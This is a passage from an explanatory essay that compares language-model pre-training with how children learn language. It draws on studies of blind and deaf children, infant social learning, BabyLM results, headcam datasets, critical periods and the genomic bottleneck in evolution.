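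Koch and colleagues' figure removes only some of this repetition. Their method accounts for patterns in a single cell's spikes over about 40 milliseconds, but it treats every fibre as an independent channel. Neighbouring cells often respond to the same part of the scene, and the researchers say that a full calculation would have to correct for this. No measurement on a piece of retina can account for repetition from one day to the next, such as a child's kitchen looking much as it did yesterday.

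Patel estimates a person's total sensory input from birth to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. He doesn't show his working, but 100 billion tokens would be about 280 for every waking second. If the total is 100 billion, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has received 150 times as much data as an adult. Converting the 144 terabytes of visual input at 4 bits per token instead gives 288 trillion tokens by the age of four. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands, and the choice between them matters more than anything else in LeCun's calculation.

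LeCun's own research gives another reason to distrust the byte count. As The Next Web describes it, he thinks it is a mistake to train a system to predict video pixel by pixel, because too much of the detail is unpredictable. If the camera pans across a room, the system can't predict what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract description of the scene and ignores the unpredictable detail. An information count gives little weight to a blank wall, which is easy to predict, but a lot to the exact pattern of leaves moving in the wind, which a child doesn't need to learn.

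Repetition is still useful, because a learner that works by prediction needs regularities. A child who has watched many cups fall off tables has better grounds for expecting the next one to fall. But the child learns much less from the hundredth cup than from the second, and both count equally toward a total in petabytes. Counting bytes therefore can't show how much of its visual input a child needs. People who grow up without some of that input are better evidence.

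### Growing up blind or deaf

Patel argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people smart. He adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, and that even this is enough. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the weaker claim that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Research supports some of this, but deaf and blind people need to be considered separately.

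The argument is strongest for blindness. Someone born blind receives almost none of the data in LeCun's calculation and can still learn language, go to university and enter a profession. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. Exact comparisons of intelligence are difficult because blind people can't take the visual parts of standard tests, and some causes of blindness also affect the brain. But blindness doesn't do the obvious and severe damage to general intelligence that we would expect if people got that intelligence from a petabyte of visual data.

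Deafness is different because it takes away very little data in LeCun's sense. A deaf child still gets the full visual stream but may miss out on language, depending on the people around them. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom don't know a sign language when the child is born. A child who can't make out enough speech and has nobody around who signs may spend several years with hardly any language.

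In *Linguistic Ability and Early Language Exposure*, Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) compared people who had learned a new language later in life. Deaf people who had used a language in infancy, whether signed or spoken, did about as well in the new language as hearing people. Deaf people with little early language did poorly. The harm extends beyond language skills. In *Language and Theory of Mind* (2007), Schick and colleagues tested whether 176 deaf children aged about four to eight understood that another person can hold a false belief. Those with deaf parents did as well as hearing children, but those with hearing parents were significantly behind, including on tasks that required few words.

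This qualifies Patel's point about deaf people but doesn't overturn it. Deaf children can do perfectly well with visual language, but they need language early. Braden's *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ* (1994), which combined many studies, found that deaf people score close to the hearing average on nonverbal tests and well below it on verbal ones. Patel offers no measurement of his own, and it is doubtful that signers take in so much less language. In *A Comparison of Sign Language and Spoken Language* (1972), Bellugi and Fischer found that people produce about half as many signs as words in the same time but get through the content at about the same pace. A deaf child in a signing family may therefore get fewer tokens without getting much less language.

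The two groups are strong evidence against using bytes as the measure. A deaf child without accessible language receives all the visual data in LeCun's calculation and still falls behind, while a blind child whose family talks to them receives almost none of it and usually learns to speak and reason normally. The comparison is imperfect, because a child nobody can converse with misses much more than words, including most of what adults would have explained.

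The evidence from people who are both deaf and blind is weaker than it seems. Helen Keller, the famous case, graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904, but she could see and hear until an illness at 19 months. By then she had begun to speak and, at the Denver rate, would have heard about 7 million words. Few people are deafblind from birth, and the causes, such as rubella during pregnancy, often damage the brain too. If a person born deafblind has a cognitive disability, it is hard to tell whether missing data contributed to it.

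### What sight might add to words

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that sight helps a child learn more from each word. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at a striped animal that resembles a horse can attach the word to something they can already pick out. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that tend to appear near "zebra". On this view, the senses ground the meanings of words by connecting them to things in the world. If so, a child may learn more from a million words heard in a kitchen than a model does from a million words of text, and the ratios in the first table exaggerate the difference in what the two have to learn from.

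Blind people are a partial test because they have to learn about appearances without seeing them. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted people to rank animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour, so language and inference had given the blind participants most of what sight would have. The disagreement about colour was surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so it should have been the easiest to learn from other people's descriptions. The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

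Blind people can still connect words to the world through their other senses. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Landau and Gleitman describe a blind three-year-old who raised her hands when they told her to "look up", while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. She had given "look" a sensible meaning based on touch. Blind children can therefore learn language without sight, but this doesn't show that people could learn it from words alone. No child has ever learned a language from text without experiencing anything the text describes.

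*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that language models learn a surprising amount about the visual world from text, and that adding images or other kinds of data has not greatly changed how quickly their errors fall as the training data grows. If the lack of pictures were the main problem, adding them should reduce the need for text much more than that. This is decent evidence against the idea that models simply need to see more. It is weaker evidence against grounding in general, because a model trained on pictures from the web can't pick up an object or ask what it is called.

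Even if grounding matters a great deal, it may not take much data. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), Helen Keller describes how her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of her hands under the spout of a pump and spelled "water" into the other until she understood that the movements were the name of what she was feeling. That took a few minutes of touch and five letters. She had probably heard the word many times as a baby, so she wasn't starting from nothing. But getting the word and the water at the same moment helped her far more than the amount of data coming through her skin.

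## Childhood as the counterpart of pre-training

Counting words and bytes shows how much a child takes in, but not whether the child learns from it the way a model does. Patel's comparison mostly treated childhood as preparation for useful work. In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) argued more specifically that babies are building something like a foundation model, a model that developers train broadly once and then adapt to many tasks.

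Foals and chicks can walk on the day they are born, while human babies stay helpless for up to a year. Cusack and colleagues matched stages of brain development across species and found that human brains are not especially immature at birth. This challenges the standard explanation since the 1960s, that a baby's large head forces an early birth, before the brain is ready. Brain scans also show that many systems in an infant's brain already process information from the senses, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Babies use ‘helpless’ infant period to learn powerful foundation models* (2024). The researchers think babies use the helpless period to find patterns in the world before they have to act on them, and that this makes later learning faster.

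Pre-training resembles childhood in several ways. Both provide general learning that isn't aimed at one job. A child starts learning before anyone knows whether she will become a nurse or a welder, and pre-training text covers both jobs along with thousands of others. Most of the data in both cases has no labels. Parents sometimes name objects for a child, but most of what she sees and hears comes without explanation, and pre-training uses text much as people wrote it. General learning also makes specific skills easier to learn later. A sixteen-year-old can learn to work a till in an afternoon because she can already read, count and talk to strangers. Developers can fine-tune a pre-trained model to sort customer complaints with a few hundred examples, which would teach a network with random weights almost nothing.

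The developmental psychologists Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) objected to the idea that infants begin by only watching and listening. Their reply, *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, argues that babies act and learn from the results from the start. Within weeks of birth, babies cry to bring someone to them. Between two and five months, they begin making sounds to get an adult to respond. By three months, their own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do. A network in pre-training does none of this, and Zettersten and colleagues conclude that the network is the really helpless one.

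Zettersten and colleagues also reasoned that if helplessness is useful pre-training, babies who start moving early should generalise less well later, because they have less of it. But babies who walk earlier tend to talk earlier. This counts against the proposal, though not decisively, since good health could bring both skills forward and an early walker loses only a month or two of helplessness.

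### Learning from someone who answers

A model can't influence its training text, but children constantly affect what they hear. In *Children's Questions* (2007), Michelle Chouinard counted the questions that four young children asked in about 230 hours of recorded conversation. The children averaged 107 questions an hour, most of them requests for information. A child who asks where the bath water goes gets an explanation when she wants one, while a model might process the same explanation between two unrelated documents, such as a recipe and a court judgment.

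Adults' responses affect learning long before children can ask questions. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment with babbling nine-month-olds. Some infants heard their mothers respond to each babble with a vowel or a word. Others heard their mothers' responses at times unrelated to their babbling. Only infants in the first group began to use the patterns of their mothers' speech.

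The best-known experiment of this kind is about foreign speech sounds. Young infants can tell apart sounds from languages they have never heard, but this ability declines sharply between six and twelve months. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse the decline in nine-month-old American infants. Native Mandarin speakers interacted with the infants in 12 laboratory sessions of 25 minutes each. A control group had similar sessions in English. Afterwards, the Mandarin group distinguished Mandarin sounds better than the control group, whose ability had declined as usual.

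The researchers then gave other infants the same speakers and material, either as video or as sound alone. Neither had any effect, though five hours of speech had taught infants something when the speaker was in the room. This is very odd from the standpoint of pre-training, because the recordings contained nearly the same data.

Infants can learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites one study in which infants regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and another in which infants learned foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home. Later experiments found that a social partner improves infants' learning of speech sounds even from a screen. The live speakers may have helped by replying, by looking at what they were talking about, or just by keeping the infants interested. Still,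 there is some evidence that children need other people for more than learning the sounds of a language. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* mentions hearing children whose deaf parents tried unsuccessfully to teach them spoken English through television.

Childhood becomes more like pre-training as it goes on. A twelve-year-old can learn from books and lectures that don't adapt to her because she already knows the language. Patel's comparison goes up to age 18, so it includes years of this kind of learning. A model learns from books from the start, without the conversations through which a child first learns language.

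### Sutton's objection to imitation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the comparison fails at a more basic level. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that language models learn by imitating people and that children don't. Patel suggested that children begin by imitating the people around them, and Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. He said animals learn by prediction and trial and error, and "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". He regards school as an exception that should not shape a theory of learning.

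Sutton uses "imitation" in the strict sense of supervised learning, where the learner receives the correct output for each input and adjusts towards it. A baby who hears "ba" gets the sound but not the lip and tongue movements that produce it, so she has to find them by trying. A language model doesn't have this problem, because the text it processes consists of the same tokens it has to produce. So even when children copy other people, they need trial and error, which pre-training leaves out.

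Children do still imitate in the ordinary sense. In *Infant Vocalizations in Response to Speech* (1996), Kuhl and Meltzoff showed infants aged 12, 16 and 20 weeks a video of a woman making vowel sounds. By 20 weeks, the infants' own sounds had moved towards the vowels they were hearing. Zettersten and colleagues date the first imitation to the early weeks of life, but this is disputed. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek and colleagues assessed 106 infants four times between one and nine weeks of age and found no reliable copying of the gestures they tested. Sutton may well be right about the beginning of "the first six months", the period he asked Patel about.

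Older children imitate more than is useful. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included actions that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so that this was visible, the chimpanzees mostly left those actions out, but the children still copied them. This is hard to describe as pure trial and error, since the children could see a shorter method.

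Patel raised a similar point about culture. Nobody can work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning", and said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton*, says the two men were talking past each other, because Patel meant science and engineering while Sutton's model of intelligence was an infant. Pre-training text is almost entirely culture, so Sutton's objection weakens the comparison with infancy more than the comparison with school. Sutton has since said that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

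Pre-training can also be read as prediction, which Sutton accepts as one of the ways animals learn. The model predicts text that somebody else wrote, and it can't influence the next token, much as a child listening to a story can't influence the next word. Sutton rejects this reading because he considers the next token an action and not an event in the world. But the model's predictions become its own behaviour only after pre-training, when a program picks a token from them and feeds it back to the model.

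### A hundred million words

If childhood is the right counterpart, a model should be able to learn a language from what a child hears. Entrants in the BabyLM competition have tested this every year since 2023, with a limit of either 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers supply a corpus, but entrants can use their own. In the third round's 100-million-word corpus, 29 million words came from conversations with children, and the rest included children's stories, film subtitles and articles from Simple English Wikipedia (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

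The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats by the door are hungry" and "The cats by the door is hungry". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives results collected by Bazin and colleagues.

| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
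| GPT-2, predicting the next word | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, filling in hidden words | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, doing both | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, doing both | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |
| Adults' combined answers | | 96% |

These are good scores for so little text. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the winners of the first round did better on its tests than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about two trillion tokens. In the third round, some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP. Models evidently don't need trillions of words to learn most of the grammar that BLiMP tests, and Bazin and colleagues note that they learn much of it from the first 10 million.

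Models trained on small corpora did less well on other abilities. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the third-round entries fell short of both the 70-billion-parameter Llama and people. On EWoK, which tests everyday knowledge, they scored only slightly above chance. One paper at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. These results fit the evidence that children also learn through their senses. A child can learn what happens to a dropped cup by watching it fall, while a small text corpus may never mention it.

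Small language models also do worse on harder tests of grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (1987), Crain and Nakayama asked 30 children aged three to five to form questions like this. The children made many mistakes, but never that one. Bazin and colleagues report that small models trained on transcripts of conversations with children do not reliably learn the correct rule. On a wider test of constructions that children rarely hear, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It scored close to chance on questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

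That last figure is a fair amount for a child of that age. Bazin and colleagues put a five-year-old's total at about 50 million words, and the Denver average implies less than half that. So the models have had at least as much language as the children who don't make the mistake, and have usually gone through it several times.

The winning methods don't look much like childhood either. ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT learn by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides of the gap. A child listening to speech can't hear the end of a sentence before predicting the middle. In the third round, the winner on text tasks among models trained on 100 million words was a diffusion model, which also learns to restore hidden words. The winner trained on 10 million words had to fill in mainly the words it still predicted poorly. The diffusion model averaged 58.4 on these tasks, below the 63.0 of the best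 GPT-BERT baseline, which used the previous year's winning method.

Interaction has so far helped small models less than the evidence about live speakers might suggest. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which entrants could use a larger model as a teacher. In the winning entry, the small model finished stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The entry averaged 54.4 on the text tasks, compared with 54.1 for the track's baseline, and was well behind the best model trained on plain text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reported similarly negative results for both dialogue data and reinforcement learning inspired by child development.

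This is weak evidence that interaction is useless, because the setup has little in common with a parent and a baby. One score for a whole story gives much less information than a correction to each token, and a story-grading model doesn't share surroundings or goals with the model it grades. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) folded the interaction and image tracks into the main ones for the 2026 round. They explained that too few people had entered, that no interactive entry had beaten the models in the main 100-million-word track and that no image-based entry had beaten its baselines.

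The new track in 2026 is for models trained on 100 million words in total of English, Dutch and Chinese. The workshop takes place in late October, but some entrants have already published their results. The best English BLiMP score in the track so far was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper about a French model. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) report that they were in first place when they submitted their results, 11 points above their baseline. They had a large language model summarise the English training text and translate it into the other two languages. Such methods are useful for languages with little text, but they weaken the comparison with children, because a model that has processed far more text helps produce the small model's 100 million words.

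### Simple sentences first

Adults speak to babies in short sentences and to teenagers in longer ones. Training a model on material of increasing difficulty is called curriculum learning, and it was the most common approach in all three completed rounds of BabyLM. Entrants have ordered the text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how deeply clauses are nested. None of these orders has consistently improved results.

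Evidence that neural networks learn language better by starting small has been mixed for decades. Jeffrey Elman (1993), in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on an artificial language and found that it learned complex sentences only if it began with simple ones or with a limited memory. Rohde and Plaut (1999) repeated the work in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence* and found no advantage in starting small.

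Methods that adapt to the model's own progress have worked better. Some entrants choose training text by its measured effect on the model's predictions, and Bazin and colleagues report that such strategies can make a substantial difference. A related method hides the words the model predicts poorly. This suggests that fixed orders may have failed because a sentence's length doesn't show whether a particular learner is ready for it. Parents can judge that from how a child responds. But no parent could measure the influence of every text, as a training program can, so the success of these methods is weak evidence about how children learn.

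Child-directed speech has been no more reliable as training data. Two GPT-2 models, one trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia, got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test. In another study, child-like text did better than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues think that if these models learned as children do, replacing speech with encyclopedia articles should matter more. That is reasonable, although both kinds of text contain the grammar BLiMP tests, and a test about mealtimes might give a different result.

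### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Text leaves out everything a child sees while hearing a word. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings of both what a child saw and what he heard. An Australian boy called Sam wore a head-mounted camera for about an hour twice a week, from the age of six months to about two years. The researchers used 61 hours of video, roughly 1% of his waking hours, and transcripts of what people said to him, which total 250,000 words according to Portside.

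Their model converted each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Contrastive training then made the lists more similar when the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. If people often said "ball" when a ball was in view, the word's numbers gradually became more like those of frames showing balls. The model had no built-in rules about words, such as that a new word refers to a whole object.

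The researchers then tested whether the model could match a word to one of four pictures. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reports that it chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Jess Sullivan, a psychologist who helped collect the recordings but didn't work on the experiment, said the result "really does shake up my worldview", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. A child might therefore learn what some objects are called just from hearing their names while seeing them.

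The result covers only a small part of word learning. The test used pictures from Sam's own recordings, in 22 categories of visible things. On photographs of objects against a white background, accuracy dropped to about 35%. The model also received transcripts in which the words were already separated, while a baby has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound.

A larger study, *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), had much less encouraging results. It trained two common kinds of model on 863 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, then tested them on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using words from their training vocabulary. Both kinds performed near chance. When trained on a similar number of captioned photographs, both kinds came close to CLIP, a widely used model trained on pictures and captions from across the web.

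Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what people say to children and what the children are looking at. To measure it, they had an existing model rate how well each utterance matched the video frame from the same moment, then shuffled the frames and rated the pairs again. The alignment score is 0 if the two sets of ratings look the same, meaning the speech carries no information about the picture, and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Captioned photographs scored 0.916 and instructional videos 0.193, but the children's recordings scored only 0.012.

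People usually don't describe what is in front of a child. They say "not now" or mention that Grandma is coming on Sunday. Children learn words anyway, perhaps by following the speaker's gaze or remembering what happened a minute earlier. The true score may be somewhat higher, because the rating model learned from web images and could miss connections obvious to a parent. But a second rating model, designed for video, gave the recordings only 0.059. The weak match also makes Sam's result less surprising, since picking out a few common objects doesn't require most utterances to match the picture.

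Models have had more success at learning about the physical world from such recordings. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a model that learned by prediction from one child's first-person video. Without further training, it could estimate depth and motion and work out which parts of a scene belong to the same object. Learning this way seems to match early childhood better than learning words from the same footage does, because the next frame is always related to the current one. The result also supports at least one of Cusack and colleagues' points, that a learner can get useful knowledge from a stream of experience without acting on it.

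*BabyVLM-V2* (2026) tested a small model trained on recordings of this kind on ten tasks adapted from assessments of young children. The model did better than GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, on some of the mathematical tasks. That is impressive for its size, but GPT-4o is now old, and the smaller model could still be much weaker at language overall.

### Words and grammar in a child's order

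If models and children learned in similar ways, they would probably find the same things easy. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2022) looked at more than 600 words that children typically learn early. For each word, they tracked the model's prediction error through training and fitted an S-shaped curve to find when the model had learned it. They then compared these points in training with the ages at which children learn the same words.

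Models and children learned words in quite different orders. How early a model learned a word depended mostly on how common it was. Frequency mattered much less for children, who tend to learn words for concrete things early. As Zettersten and colleagues point out, many of a child's first words also belong to social routines, such as "bye-bye" and "uh-oh". The small models that Chang and colleagues tracked began with "the", commas and full stops. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because infants notice words like "the" well before they say them. Even so, children have practical reasons to use some words before others, such as "up" when they want to be picked up, and models have no such reasons.

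The evidence on grammar is more mixed. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language Acquisition: Do Children and Language Models Follow Similar Learning Stages?*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from scratch and compared them with the speech of 54 children aged from 18 months to six years. The models acquired grammatical skills in a consistent order, as children do, but only some of the stages matched the children's. Even a match can have a mundane explanation, since nearly any learner will master short, common patterns before longer, rarer ones.

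BabyLM's third round tested models on the past tense of invented verbs. The models' answers came no closer to people's during the first 10 to 50 million words of training, counting repeats, but then began to improve. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models might have shifted from memorising forms to learning a rule. Jean Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) showed that children of four and five can often add the regular ending to a verb they have never heard. At the Denver rate, children that age would have heard about 20 million words, which is within the models' range. This is one of the better matches between models and children, but it covers only one skill, and the range is wide enough that the match could easily be chance.

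Age has a clear effect on how well people learn a second language. Infants' sensitivity to the frequencies of speech sounds begins to weaken at about ten months, according to *Theta brain rhythms index perceptual narrowing in infant speech perception*, and even extensive training rarely gives adults a firm grasp of foreign sounds. The ability to learn grammar lasts longer. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition*, used test results from about 670,000 people to estimate that it is preserved until about 17 and then falls. Other researchers have reanalysed the data and doubt that the fall is so abrupt for every kind of learner.

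Some scientists have explained this decline as a side effect of learning the first language, which settles into the brain's connections and makes them harder to change. Language models are a good way to test this explanation because their capacity to learn doesn't mature on a biological schedule. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models on pairs of languages and varied when the second one began. Models that started the second language late did not learn it worse. The models also forgot the first language when training on it stopped, whereas people who emigrate as adults usually keep theirs.

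The team could produce something like a critical period by adding a penalty, partway through training, for changing the weights that mattered most to the first language. This made the second language harder to learn and protected the first. The experiment suggests that learning one language doesn't by itself cause a critical period, at least in this kind of network. In people, the maturation of the brain may cause it. Engineers usually make the weight updates smaller towards the end of pre-training, which also reduces a model's capacity to change, but they can make them larger again at any time, and nobody can do the equivalent for an adult learning a new language.

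### What a child-sized model could prove

Suppose a network with random weights went through 50 million words once, in the order a child hears them, and ended up with a five-year-old's grammar. That would prove that a learner can get grammar from a child's input without starting with any knowledge specific to language. Showing that children learn this way would also require the network to make children's mistakes, learn things in a similar order and be impaired by the same deprivations. For example, a model that learned equally well from a live speaker and a recording would be a poor model of the infants in the Mandarin experiment.

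Such a network might also start with an advantage from its design, even though its weights are random. Entrants in BabyLM try many designs, and the organisers use previous winners as baselines for the next round. After enough rounds, the surviving design would reflect much of what had already worked on language. In Turing's distinction between evolution and education, this search is closer to evolution.

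A model's failure to learn grammar proves less than a success would. Bazin and colleagues stress that the shortcomings of current models show only that these networks, with these training methods, haven't learned grammar from this text, not that grammar has to be inborn. The models could lack innate knowledge, but they could also lack the ability to act, a speaker who responds, or a learning method that gets more out of each sentence. BabyLM's attempts to add images and teachers were too crude to rule out these other explanations.

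The failures still count against the claim that pre-training and childhood do the same job in the same way. Cusack and colleagues emphasized that both make later learning easier, but models trained on a child-sized amount of text get only part of this benefit. They can adapt to new tasks through further training, but not reliably through in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues found this when they considered testing in-context learning, and they cite earlier work in which the mechanisms for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times as many as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood, yet children can learn a new game from a few examples before they start school.

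## Evolution as the counterpart of pre-training

Children may be able to learn a language from so little speech because they don't start from nothing. Animals have had nervous systems for more than half a billion years. If natural selection has built some of what those animals needed into a newborn's brain, it is unfair to compare a model's training data only with what a child has heard since birth. On this view, pre-training corresponds to evolution, and a child's learning corresponds to what a model learns after pre-training.

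### Karpathy's zebra

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. Running takes balance, vision and precise control of four legs, and the foal has had hardly any time to learn these by trial and error. He concluded that evolution had built the ability in. He also thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

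Research on walking supports him. *A Unifying Model for Timing of Walking Onset in Humans and Other Mammals* (Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni, 2009) compared about two dozen species and found that the time from conception to the first steps depends mainly on the size of the adult brain. Human babies start walking at about the time their brain size predicts, even though they practise for months first and a zebra has almost no chance to practise. Practice therefore seems to affect the timing less than one might expect.

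A network with random weights has no such head start. In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random clicking almost never earns a reward, so such an agent has little to learn from. He now thinks the project came far too early, because the agent needed a language model to start from. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay from the same month, he calls this the cold start problem. Evolution solves it for animals. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he wrote. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate a great deal of text, after which it earns rewards often enough to learn from them.

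Karpathy didn't claim that the two processes work alike. He told Patel that AI companies are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because their models come from imitating what people have put on the internet. Evolution and pre-training also provide very different feedback. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. If a mouse dies because it noticed a hawk too late, its species gets no information about what the mouse should have done. Pre-training supplies the right answer for every token. In this respect, evolution looks more like the reinforcement learning that comes after pre-training.

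### Less than a gigabyte

Patel's main objection is that evolution can pass on what it has found only through the genome, which is small. DNA uses four chemical letters, so each position can carry 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, so it can hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte for each position, four times what is needed. The weights of the largest K2 model take up about 1,000 times as much space as the genome, and Patel estimates that leading models take up terabytes.

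The brain is larger still. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A list of where every connection leads would therefore take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection. Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

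In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel concludes that the genome is too small to store weights pre-trained by evolution. This rules out the most literal version of the comparison, in which a baby is born with every connection already adjusted. But the limit applies only to details that have to be listed one by one. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a billion neurons as easily as a hundred. The objection therefore depends on whether short rules can also produce useful wiring.

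Zador calls the limit the genomic bottleneck, and he is convinced that animals inherit many abilities despite it. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Rats also avoid the smell of fox urine without having to learn that foxes are dangerous. Zador argues that natural selection favours such abilities because an animal that performs well at birth is more likely to survive its first month than one that has to learn.

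He also suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because a genome too small to record details has to keep whatever is most general. As evidence that the human genome could have been larger, he notes that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA. This is weak evidence, since most of a lungfish's extra DNA appears to be repeated sequences, which may have accumulated for reasons unrelated to its brain.

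### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can encode a specific skill. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger network that performed a task. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that help growing nerve fibres find their partners. The genomic network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them.

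The researchers gave the large network random weights and trained it briefly on the task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could, used it to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the simplest experiment. They mainly tested how well a newly generated network did before any training of its own. The table shows the results for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

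| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated weights for the digits reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes. On a video game where the player shoots down enemy ships, initial performance stayed excellent with up to about 3,500-fold compression.

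This answers part of Patel's objection, because a genome can evidently pass on a skill without storing every weight. But 3,500 is still far short of 600,000, and recognising digits is much easier than most of what a brain does. The researchers point out that the smallest workable genome in their method grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so bigger networks might allow much greater compression. Nobody has shown this at close to the scale of a brain.

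The generated networks started well ahead but, to the researchers' surprise, learned no faster afterwards. On the photographs, their learning curve looked like that of a network trained from random weights, with the early part of training removed. If evolution gave people only this kind of head start, that would explain why babies can do some things early, but not why people later learn new skills from so few examples.

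The results were better when the second task was related to the first. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through a set of house-number photographs to learn the task. A network that started from the weights learned on the colour photographs needed only one pass, as did one that started from the compressed version, which carried over 92 times fewer numbers. But a compressed network for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The early layers of an image network seem to contain features that help with many kinds of pictures, while the last layers are specific to the original task and hinder learning a new one.

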